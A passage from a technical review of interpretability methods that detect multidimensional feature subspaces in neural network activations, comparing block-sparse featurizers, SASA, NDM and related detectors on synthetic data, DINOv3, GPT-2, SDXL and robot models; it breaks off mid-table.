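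### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from the additive mixture of manifolds, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few active manifolds. They add the assumption that each manifold lies in a subspace of $b$ dimensions, which gives

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the set of active features and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The rows of $D_g$ are $b$ perpendicular unit vectors, and the $b$ numbers in $z_g$ are the point's coordinates in the subspace those vectors span.

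Recovering the features from $x$ also requires an assumption about which values of $z_g$ are likely. Fel and colleagues suppose that each feature is active with a small probability and that, when it is active, its point is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball. The most probable explanation of $x$ then minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks})$$

The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active block, wherever its point lies, because the assumption makes all positions in the ball equally likely. The penalty increases with the amount of noise and the rarity of the features, though its exact value also depends on the units of measurement, since the derivation compares a probability with a probability density.

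The ball is filled, so the method assumes nothing about circles or helices. A block identifies only the subspace, so the researchers apply PCA to the block's contributions over many inputs to see the shape inside it.

A block's axes are arbitrary, so a penalty on the block should not depend on them. Rotating the axes of the weekday plane changes every day's coordinates but not the plane or the points. It would also change an L1 penalty. If Monday is at (1, 0), its L1 penalty is 1, but after a rotation of 45 degrees its coordinates are (0.71, 0.71) and the penalty is 1.41. The only property of a point that every rotation preserves is its norm, or distance from zero, so a penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of axes must depend only on the block's norm.

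Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally infeasible for large dictionaries. Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- The vanilla version learns an encoder and a dictionary separately. For each input, it keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way but keeps the directions within each block perpendicular. It encodes and decodes with the same directions, apart from one learned scaling factor.
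- The group lasso version subtracts a threshold from each block's norm and sets a block to zero if its norm is below the threshold. Training also penalizes the sum of the norms.

None of these detectors applies a ReLU to the coordinates. A ReLU would turn Thursday's (−0.90, 0.43) into (0, 0.43), which points between Tuesday and Wednesday.

To encode an activation by hand, suppose a layer has six dimensions. The weekday block uses the first two and the month block the next two. A colour block uses the directions (0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so it overlaps with the weekday block. If January is at (1, 0) on the month circle, March is at (0.50, 0.87), and the activation for a Tuesday in March is (0.62, 0.78, 0.50, 0.87, 0, 0). A Grassmannian featurizer with a scaling factor of 1 and $k$ = 2 takes the dot product of the activation with each direction:

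| Block | Coordinates | Norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.00 | Kept |
| Month | (0.50, 0.87) | 1.00 | Kept |
| Colour | (0.37, 0) | 0.37 | Set to zero |

Multiplying the remaining coordinates by their directions and adding the results gives back the activation exactly. With the same directions and a threshold of 0.4, the group lasso version would also remove the colour block, but it would shrink Tuesday to (0.37, 0.47), which is too close to zero but still at Tuesday's angle. Subtracting 0.4 from each coordinate separately would give (0.22, 0.38), which is about 8 degrees closer to Wednesday.

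The idea predates its use in interpretability. Yuan and Lin introduced the group lasso in 2006 to select groups of related variables in regression. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used independent subspace analysis to learn groups of filters from natural images. They used only the total energy of each group and discarded the position within it, which block-sparse featurizers keep.

### A penalty that adapts the rank

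The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) by Dalili and Mahdavi is close to the vanilla version. It has $K$ groups of $r$ latents each. An encoder $E_k$ maps the activation $h$ to the $r$ coordinates of group $k$, a gate keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norms, and a decoder $D_k$ maps their coordinates back. SASA adds a penalty on the rank of each group, because features differ in dimension and a fixed $r$ will be too large for many of them:

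$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|h_i - \hat{h}_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_*$$

The last symbol is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix passes on its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose a single group handles all the inputs, and one direction has a mean squared value of $v$. Passing it on with strength $w$ adds $v(1-w)^2 + \lambda w$ to the loss, which is smallest at $w = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$, or at $w = 0$ if that value is negative. On a circle of radius 1, both directions have $v = 0.5$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the group passes them on at a strength of 0.9. A direction containing only weak noise, with $v = 0.04$, gets a strength of zero, so the group uses only two of its $r$ dimensions.

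The penalty also discourages splitting a circle between groups. The total loss is 0.19 if one group represents the whole circle. It rises to 0.33 if two groups each represent the points closer to one of the axes, because the penalty then applies to two maps of the plane. An L1 penalty on individual latents encourages splitting, because adding directions within a plane lowers it.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that every global minimum of this objective routes almost all of a feature's points to one group and that the group's map spans exactly the feature's subspace. The theorem assumes that

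- the activations contain only this one feature, of at least two dimensions,
- its points are evenly distributed over a full sphere of radius $t$ in its $d$-dimensional subspace,
- the group size $r$ is at least $d$,
- only one group is active per input, and
- $\lambda$ is between 0 and $t^2/d$.

These assumptions leave out the main difficulty, which is telling several superposed features apart. If the subspaces are already known and overlap by at most 0.1, an older result guarantees that a step-by-step search can identify up to five active ones. SASA has to learn the subspaces and choose among them in a single step, and the researchers leave that case open. The proof also requires every part of a sphere to vary in all $d$ directions. Seven exact weekday points do not satisfy this, because a group that received only Mondays would get data along only one direction. The theorem concerns global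 minima and does not show that training reaches one.

They also calculate how many activations are enough to estimate a subspace. For a plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with 10% error and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 530,000. The lower bound for an SAE that covers the circle with 16 lines was only 86, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the first is sufficient and the second is necessary. When the permitted error falls tenfold, the number of activations sufficient for a subspace grows by a factor of 100 whatever the feature's dimension $d$, while the number of lines grows by a factor of about $10^{d-1}$. The theory therefore shows a clear advantage for subspaces only for features with four or more dimensions.

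### Regions, experts and quadratic latents

Other detectors start from different assumptions about how activations arise. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides activation space into regions and describes a point in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, and the columns of $W_k$ span a low-dimensional subspace that captures variation around it. If a region is centred on (5, 0) and varies along the second axis, the model describes the activation (5.1, 2) as the centre plus an offset of about 2, and treats the remaining 0.1 as noise. For each activation, the model calculates the probability that it came from each region, then averages the regions' reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities. Rotating the columns of $W_k$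 among themselves leaves the model unchanged, so here too only the subspace is meaningful.

SMixAE (Francel, 2026) is closer to a block-sparse featurizer. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder applies a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor, then divides the result among several "experts", each of which compresses its share to a few coordinates. A gate keeps the experts with the largest norms, choosing them across a batch instead of separately for each input.

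Bilinear autoencoders are used to find quadratic features. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) describes a basic version in which each latent is the product of two linear functions of the activation, $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$. The autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the activation's coordinates rather than the coordinates themselves. For GPT-2 small, that would be 768 × 768 = 589,824 products, but Dooms and Gauderis rearrange the loss so that training doesn't have to compute them explicitly.

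A sum of quadratic latents can detect a whole shape. For example, the latents $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ sum to 1 at every point of the weekday circle. The plane can be read directly from the coefficients, without running the autoencoder on any text. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) build such sums into the architecture in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Each of their composite latents is a fixed, sparse combination of squared readings, and its region of high activation can be an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid.

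Quadratic latents have two drawbacks for this purpose. An activation and its negative have identical products, so the method cannot distinguish Monday from the opposite point on the circle, halfway between Thursday and Friday. Also, when features add, their products do not simply add. If $x = a + b$, the products of $x$ include cross terms between $a$ and $b$ that belong to neither feature.

### Recovery of known manifolds

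To compare detectors, Fel and colleagues created 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the other half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, discs, spheres and helices. Each feature had its own randomly oriented subspace of up to three dimensions. The dimensions of these subspaces added up to about 237, nearly twice the number available, so the features were in superposition. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, with no noise added. The researchers scaled all the features to the same average size and trained each detector on 300,000 activations.

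They then matched each feature to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block explained on its own. For the TopK SAE, they replaced the single block with the best-fitting latents, using as many latents as the feature had ambient dimensions. They report results for each method at its best setting.

| Detector | Variance explained | After repair |
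|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The repairs bring the other two subspace detectors closer to a block-sparse featurizer. For SMixAE, the researchers removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each input.

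The mixture's problem is more basic, because it assumes that each activation comes from one region, but here each activation is a sum of four features. Suppose one component of the mixture describes the weekday plane and another the month plane, and an activation is the sum of a weekday point and a month point. Each component reconstructs its own point, but the weights must add up to 1, so equal weights produce half of each. The weights represent uncertainty about which component produced the activation, so they cannot show that both are present. The mixture could instead use a separate region for every combination of features, but there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four features out of 128. To repair the method, Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces that the mixture had learned, selected the few that best fitted each activation, and added their contributions. They call this a heuristic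 because it abandons the model's assumption about how activations arise.

The jump from 0.38 to 0.88 shows how much the result depends on the match between detector and data. A block-sparse featurizer inverts the same equation that generated the data, which adds together a few active features, each in a subspace of at most three dimensions. A mixture of factor analyzers would have the same advantage if each activation came from a single region with its own centre. If all the features were independent line segments, an ordinary SAE would match the data and larger blocks would have unnecessary dimensions.

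The score also favours blocks, because it requires one block to account for each feature. An SAE that spreads a circle over twenty latents could get a low score even if it reconstructs every activation accurately. The score reasonably measures whether a detector keeps features together, but it assumes the features are the shapes the researchers put in.

The experiment therefore shows that block-sparse featurizers can recover additive manifolds where they exist, but not that networks contain them. Fel and colleagues concentrate on vision models and suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language "would mismatch the prior".

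### Features that split across two blocks

Block-sparse featurizers have trouble even with data that match their assumptions. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on a similar collection of 128 features, with four active at a time. They gave it 256 three-dimensional blocks and allowed four to be active, so that every feature could fit in one block. For comparison, they trained an SAE with the same number of parameters and regrouped its latents in two ways, both based on when the latents were active. They also used a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together.

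| Detector | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, regrouped by the first method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The ranking matches that of the earlier experiment, but regrouping the SAE's latents narrows the gap. Regrouping brings the SAE to within 0.12 of the blocks when features are independent. It works less well when features are correlated, because latents for different features are then often active together.

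The score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may be because Fel and colleagues chose the best setting for each method, but Jerpelea and Ananthram do not explain it. They did trace their own low score to some features repeatedly splitting across two blocks, which they saw across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori usually stayed in one block, while the other shapes split in some runs but not others. Every feature stayed whole in at least one run, so none was impossible to capture.

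In this splitting, the two blocks tend to take nearly perpendicular components of a shape, whereas in SAE tiling, latents respond to different regions of it. If the shape were the weekday circle, one block might hold the first coordinate and the other the second. Each block would be active over most of the circle, but neither could reproduce it alone.

Features split across blocks whether the dictionary had 128, 256 or 512 blocks, even though 128 would be exactly one per feature. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active instead of four, no feature stayed in a single block.

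Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that had split a feature between them. Typically, both blocks began to specialize in the feature at about the third epoch, and their subspaces became more alike for a while before moving apart. The researchers suspect that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest directions. Each block then learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once the two cover different parts of the feature, removing either would increase the error. However, they would reconstruct the feature best if they were active together, which the limit of four active blocks discourages. The researchers say they do not fully understand why the split persists.

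Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the featurizer selects blocks during training:

1. Go through the blocks in order of decreasing norm and accept the first.
2. Skip any later block whose subspace overlaps with that of an accepted block by more than 0.1, and record a win for the accepted one.
3. Stop when $k$ blocks have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other permanently whenever they compete.

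Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer reconstruct it together on one input. Whichever is selected has to reconstruct the whole feature, so both move towards the same subspace until their overlap passes 0.5 and one of them loses its place. Blocks for different features are not pushed together in this way, and they drift apart. The contests begin only after about 16 epochs because many unrelated blocks overlap early in training. On the correlated data, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. The two thresholds are based on how blocks behave on this kind of data, so other activations may need different values.

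A single block size causes the opposite problem, merging. In some runs, one three-dimensional block held up to three unrelated line segments. A rotation can separate these segments, so the block is reducible. A three-dimensional block is therefore not necessarily an irreducible three-dimensional feature.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to prevent merging by providing 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. Selecting blocks by norm favoured the large ones, which then represented most of the line segments. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's dimension favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension failed in a similar way, and so did replacing the fixed number of active blocks with learned thresholds. They calculated that a correct assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss than blocks of equal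 size. Training did not reach this assignment, because moving a feature to another block would first raise the loss for a long time.

The nuclear-norm penalty in SASA addresses the same problem by letting large groups use fewer dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on synthetic features of known dimension, using effective rank to measure how many dimensions a group used. For one-dimensional features, the penalty reduced this number from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still about four times as many as needed. For eight-dimensional features, the groups still used 7.9 dimensions with the penalty.

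### Dividing the whole space

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), the method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divides the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces rather than selecting a few active blocks from a large dictionary. Every activation has a component in each subspace. The dimensions of the subspaces add up to the dimension of the layer, so superposition can occur only within a subspace.

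The method assumes that features form groups of mutually exclusive alternatives. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "a" but not both. Suppose a three-dimensional layer represents the subject of a sentence with three directions in the horizontal plane, one for each of three names, and the tense with the two directions of the vertical axis. Every activation combines one name with one tense. In the horizontal plane, the points then lie on three lines, and each point has close neighbours. In a vertical plane, names and tenses mix, the points spread out, and neighbours are further apart. NDM therefore looks for the rotation $R$ that minimizes

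$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n} \text{dist}\big(\hat{h}_n^{(s)}, \hat{h}_{n^*}^{(s)}\big)$$

where $\hat{h}_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation $n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. Small distances between neighbours indicate low entropy. A rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the total entropy of the subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. During training, NDM also merges subspaces that share too much information.

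The first test used a small ReLU network that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The network placed the groups in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each. Using only the activations, NDM divided the space into two six-dimensional subspaces, each depending on one group. It also came close to the correct division for other numbers of features and groups. As with the block-sparse featurizers, the data had the structure the method assumes.

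The second test used GPT-2 small, in which earlier research had identified the circuits for two tasks. One is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to complete a phrase about a period of years with an end year later than the start year. The researchers changed one piece of information in the input, patched one subspace at a time, and measured the effect on the output. If subspaces work like variables, one subspace should account for most of the effect. The researchers measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which for ten subspaces is 0 if all have the same effect and 0.9 if only one has any. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

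| Information | Layer | NDM | Clustered SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Position of the subject | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Position of the subject | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Name of the subject | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Last two digits of the start year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The comparison method groups SAE latents with a procedure adapted from Engels and colleagues. On the raw effects, NDM averages 0.69 and the clusters 0.68. NDM's advantage comes from two other versions of the score, which divide each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance. Over all three versions, NDM averages 0.71 and the clusters 0.56, while PCA reaches at most 0.38 and a random rotation 0.21. These adjustments are reasonable, since patching a larger subspace replaces more of the activation. But the NDM results use the hyperparameters that did best on these same tests, which may have inflated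 them.

To interpret each subspace, the researchers took an activation and searched about a million activations for those most similar to it within that subspace. For one occurrence of the token "a" in layer 4, the matches in one subspace were other occurrences of "a". The matches in a second subspace shared the preceding token "under", those in a third shared the position in the text, and those in a fourth shared the topic of licences and permission. These roles were mostly consistent across inputs, though some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

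The third test used two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, whose circuits are not known in detail. A prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asked for the field of the prize. The model could answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name leaves the model with no fact to recall. Replacing only the first mention disrupts copying, because the later name no longer matches the first.

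Without patching, Qwen copied from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace in layer 11 with activations from prompts in which both names were invented raised this to 100%. Patching it with activations from prompts in which only the first name was invented had no effect. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had subspaces that mattered much more for one source of the answer than for the other. With the baseline divisions, a subspace that affected one source typically affected both.

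These interventions show that subspaces learned without labels can separate two mechanisms in a language model, but the subspaces are much larger than the weekday plane. NDM started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so it could divide GPT-2's 768 dimensions into at most 24 parts, and a two-dimensional circle could appear only as a small part of one of them.

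## What subspace detectors find in trained models

Nobody knows the true features of a trained model, so the evidence about what a detector has found is indirect. Researchers measure how compactly the detector describes the activations, how many dimensions its blocks use, whether the blocks match known properties of the input, and whether changing the blocks changes the model's output. Much of this evidence comes from one company, Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting and changing models. Its researchers also developed the block-sparse featurizers. Smaller studies from Pennsylvania State University and Columbia University provide a partial check.

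### Counting bits in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained their three featurizers on DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels. DINOv3 divides an image into patches and computes 768 numbers for each one. Larger blocks always reconstructed these activations better, so reconstruction alone could not settle the best block size. The researchers therefore counted how many bits it would take to transmit an activation to within a fixed error. For a dictionary $D$ of $G$ blocks, with $k$ active per activation and $N$ activations to transmit, the cost of each activation is

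$$L(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D)$$

- The first term is the cost of naming the $k$ active blocks.
- $L(z)$ is the cost of the coordinates inside those blocks. A coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ costs about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the permitted error. If the variance is 16 times the permitted error, the cost is 2 bits.
- $L(r)$ is the cost of the residual, the part of the activation that the blocks miss. It follows the same formula, direction by direction.
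- $L(D)$ is the cost of the dictionary, which all the activations share. A three-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space takes 3 × 765 = 2,295 numbers to specify. For 8,192 such blocks and 100 million activations, this adds about 2.5 bits per activation.

The main comparison uses an error limit of 20% of the variance. To choose this limit, the researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes trained on the exact values. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until the error reached about 20%. Depth estimation was more sensitive, keeping 95% of its accuracy only up to an error of about 10%.

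Blocks can save bits in the first term, which specifies what is active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits. If each block has three dimensions, those 10 blocks contain 30 of the dictionary's 3,000 directions. An SAE that had to select those 30 directions separately would need about 239 bits. Both codes then transmit 30 coordinates, so the blocks save about 161 bits.

The saving depends on how the SAE represents each feature. If it tiles the features and needs only one latent for each, specifying 10 of 3,000 directions takes 94 bits, and encoding 10 coordinates instead of 30 takes another 20 bits, at 2 bits per coordinate. The total is 114 bits, against 138 for the blocks, so the blocks give the shorter description only if the SAE's cruder approximation adds more than 24 bits to the residual.

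The Grassmannian featurizer, which keeps the directions within a block perpendicular, described DINOv3's activations in the fewest bits at block sizes of 2 to 4. Single directions needed more bits at every dictionary size and every number of active units. The best block size fell as the dictionary grew, probably because a large dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. Description length changed little near the best block size, and Fel and colleagues consider the direction of the effect more reliable than any particular block size.

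### The SAE baseline

The SAE in this comparison is a featurizer with blocks of size one. It has the same number of units as the block featurizer, and the same number are active. With 8,192 units and 16 active, the SAE has 8,192 directions and transmits 16 coordinates, while a featurizer with three-dimensional blocks has 24,576 directions and transmits 48. Identifying the active units takes the same number of bits in both cases, so the block featurizer's measured advantage comes from its extra coordinates, which save more bits on the residual than they take to transmit.

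A comparison at equal numbers of directions and active coordinates would reflect that blocks need fewer bits to specify which units are active. For example, 4,096 four-dimensional blocks with 8 active have as many directions and active coordinates as an SAE with 16,384 latents and 32 active. Specifying which units are active takes 81 bits for the blocks and 330 for the SAE. Fel and colleagues trained featurizers of both sizes but based their conclusion on comparisons at equal numbers of units.

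Grassmannian blocks did better at every setting, so they also beat the best SAE in the experiment. But the SAEs had at most 64 active latents and 32,768 directions, while the block dictionaries had up to 384 active coordinates and 131,072 directions. A larger SAE might have come closer. The baseline SAE benefits from latents that can take negative values, since each can cover both ends of a line. But its Grassmannian version is at a disadvantage because it has to encode and decode with the same directions, which most SAEs don't.

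For the vanilla featurizer, which learns its encoder and decoder separately, the block size that gave the shortest description ranged from 1 (a single direction) to 3, depending on the setting.

Even with a perfectly matched baseline, a shorter code would support only the descriptive sense of "fundamental unit". Grouping directions saves bits whenever they tend to be active together, which can happen without a shared feature. For example, if photographs of beaches nearly always show both sand and sea, giving the sand and sea directions one shared label uses fewer bits than labeling each separately, even if the amounts of sand and sea vary independently.

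### How many dimensions a block uses

Fel and colleagues also gave blocks more dimensions than the blocks seemed to need and measured how many were used. Their main measure was the stable rank, the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along the largest principal axis. The stable rank is 1 for points on a line and 2 for points spread evenly around a circle. If the variances along three axes are 4, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.5.

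The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. In Goodfire's summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. They base this on an average over 32,000 blocks and add that a block's stable rank rarely exceeds 4. With an average near 3 and few blocks above 4, most blocks must use more than one direction.

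However, a high stable rank does not make a block irreducible, because stable rank depends on the variances along the axes and not on whether the coordinates are independent. A round Gaussian cloud in three dimensions has a stable rank of 3, yet it splits into three independent features. A block that merges three unrelated line segments can also have a stable rank of 3, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found such merging in their synthetic tests.

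The number of dimensions also depends on how it is measured. Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, gives more weight to the many weaker directions. By this measure, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used roughly ten of their 16 dimensions (about 60% to 66%). The two results are compatible because a block with a third of its variance along one axis and the rest spread evenly over the other 15 has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of 11.5. "Three-dimensional" fairly describes how the variance is concentrated, but a three-dimensional block might miss much of what the larger block represents.

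### Lighting, shadows and pretzels

Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks correspond to known properties of images by rendering twelve three-dimensional objects, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They then searched DINOv3 for blocks whose contributions changed with the lighting across all twelve objects. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked how much shadow the object cast. Both were active for every object, so they do not depend on which one is present. The norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun.

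This is good evidence that the detector can find a physical property that nobody labelled. It is weaker evidence that the property needs a subspace, because a single direction could track brightness, which is a single number. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to spread lighting over many latents, one for each region and intensity, but the lighting experiment does not measure this.

One study compared blocks and SAE latents as detectors of ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. For each class, it used the unit with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. Blocks scored higher, and the gap grew with block size. However, a block's detector could use the most useful direction within the block, whereas an SAE latent has only one direction.

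Fel and colleagues tested a subspace by intervening in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image generator that starts with noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. They found a 16-dimensional block for pretzels, asked for a picture of a pretzel, and held the block at a point chosen from real activations during four steps. Different points produced pretzels with different twists, braids and knots.

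For hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a two-dimensional grid to the cloud of points in the block and generated a picture for each grid point. Neighbouring pictures were similar. The brim angle, crown shape and orientation changed gradually across the hat grid, and the milk pattern, spoon position and cup design changed across the coffee grid.

The block affects what SDXL draws, and its position affects more than the presence of a hat. But brim, crown and orientation could be three separate features that share a block. To find out, researchers would have to test whether some rotation of the block gives each property its own direction. They could also edit an equal number of SAE latents to see whether those control the picture as well.

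### Most features split in an independent test

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained featurizers with three-dimensional blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They rendered images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape, and found blocks dedicated to each property. They also removed blocks and inserted them into activations for labelled photographs, and report that the blocks causally affected the features they represented.

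However, most features were split among several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effects. They describe these experiments only briefly and give no figures for how often splitting occurred, so the result is a reason for caution rather than a measured rate. Splitting affects the estimates of dimension because a block's stable rank equals that of a feature only if the block holds the whole feature and nothing else. A feature split across two perpendicular blocks has more dimensions than either block shows.

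To compare DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a joint dictionary with some blocks shared by both models and others reserved for one. They then searched it for the blocks from each model's separate featurizer, matching blocks by how often they were active together. The joint dictionary recovered 82% of the DINOv3 blocks but only 53% of the CLIP blocks. The researchers leave open whether CLIP's features are harder to recover or largely overlap with DINOv3's.

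### A matched comparison in GPT-2

Detectors that work on images may not suit text, and Fel and colleagues doubt that they do. Dalili and Mahdavi ran a direct test on language, comparing SASA, their subspace-aware autoencoder, with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each detector had 24,576 directions, a target of 120 active coordinates per token, and 300 million training tokens. SASA's directions were arranged in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token.

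These budgets are closer to equal than those in the DINOv3 comparison, but SASA was trained with normalized inputs and learning-rate warmup, while the SAEs had neither.

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
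| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the detector's output replaces the original activations. A score of 100% means the predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0% means they are as bad as with all activations set to zero. SASA falls 1.3 points short of 100% and the best SAE falls 0.3 points short, so SASA worsens the predictions about four times as much.

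Absorption occurs when a unit that normally represents a property responds weakly or not at all to some inputs because another unit represents the property there instead. For example, a weekday latent might respond to every day except Tuesday, for which the SAE has a separate latent. The absorption score estimates how much of the property's representation comes from other units when the main ones respond too weakly. Dalili and Mahdavi averaged it over ten families of words, including weekdays, months, countries and colours.

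The choice of unit may explain part of SASA's lower family absorption. An SAE unit has one direction and a SASA unit has six, so a single SASA unit can represent the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday. When the researchers reduced each SASA unit to two directions, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate.

The first-letter test applies the same idea to the first letter of a word. It scores single coordinates for every detector, including SASA, which removes the advantage of larger units. SASA still did best at the main setting, but it had more absorption than BatchTopK with 60 active coordinates (10.7% against 9.1%) and more than TopK with twice as many directions and 120 active coordinates (16.6% against 13.2%).

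Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family can also be used to identify which member is present. For weekdays, for example, the researchers selected the one SASA group or up to six SAE latents that best detected the family, then trained a linear classifier on their activations to name the day. A unit qualified only if it responded to at least half of the family's examples. If all seven days are equally common, a latent that responds only to Tuesday cannot qualify, even if it identifies Tuesday perfectly.

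The result shows that SASA's family detectors contain more information about the members, but the SAEs may still contain this information elsewhere. With up to 24 directions instead of six, the gap narrowed, with SASA at 94.8% and the best SAE at 86.7%.

In the automated interpretability test, a language model describes a unit based on examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The three SAEs scored between 86.3% and 88.4%, all above SASA. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group covering several related values is harder to capture in one description. The test also uses only the group's norm, not where the activation lies within the group.

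Individual groups do not always correspond clearly to single features. In GPT-2, one group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. It may represent one feature for calendar terms or merge several. In Mistral 7B, one group held all twelve months in a ring, but eight groups met the criteria for responding to month names, and two of these supplied 67% of the eight groups' total activation. The months were still less fragmented than in the SAE, where the corresponding criteria selected 77 latents.

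Dalili and Mahdavi do not compare description lengths. Naming 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 179 bits, while naming 120 of 24,576 latents takes about 1,089. If all 768 directions of the residual had to be transmitted, SASA's residual variance would have to be about five times the SAE's to cancel this difference. Blocks may therefore compress GPT-2's activations well despite their lower reconstruction score. To settle the question, researchers would have to calculate all four terms and let the SAE use the number of active latents that gives the shortest description.

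### Robot models

Robot models combine vision and language with continuous variables such as position, so they might suit block-sparse featurizers better than text models do. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) examines models that turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. Its main comparisons used featurizers with 21 active blocks of three dimensions and SAEs with 63 active latents, so both had 63 active coordinates. When each block had 16 dimensions available, the average stable rank in one model was about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

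Individual blocks predicted robot state and task progress better than individual latents did, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more than removing a latent did. Both results are partly expected because a block has three coordinates instead of one, so the probe gets more inputs and removal deletes more.

A more informative test changed the robot's target. The robot was instructed to pick up one of two objects on the table, and the researchers searched for the smallest set of features they could change to send the arm towards the other. They made these changes at the noun in the instruction, at the image patches showing the table, or at the token from which the model reads out its movement. The recovery score compares the resulting movement with the one produced by replacing the full activation, in situations not used in the search.

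| Where the change was made | Blocks (coordinates) | Recovery with blocks | SAE latents | Recovery with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 2.15 (6.5) | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 (61.2) | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Movement readout | 1.00 (3) | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

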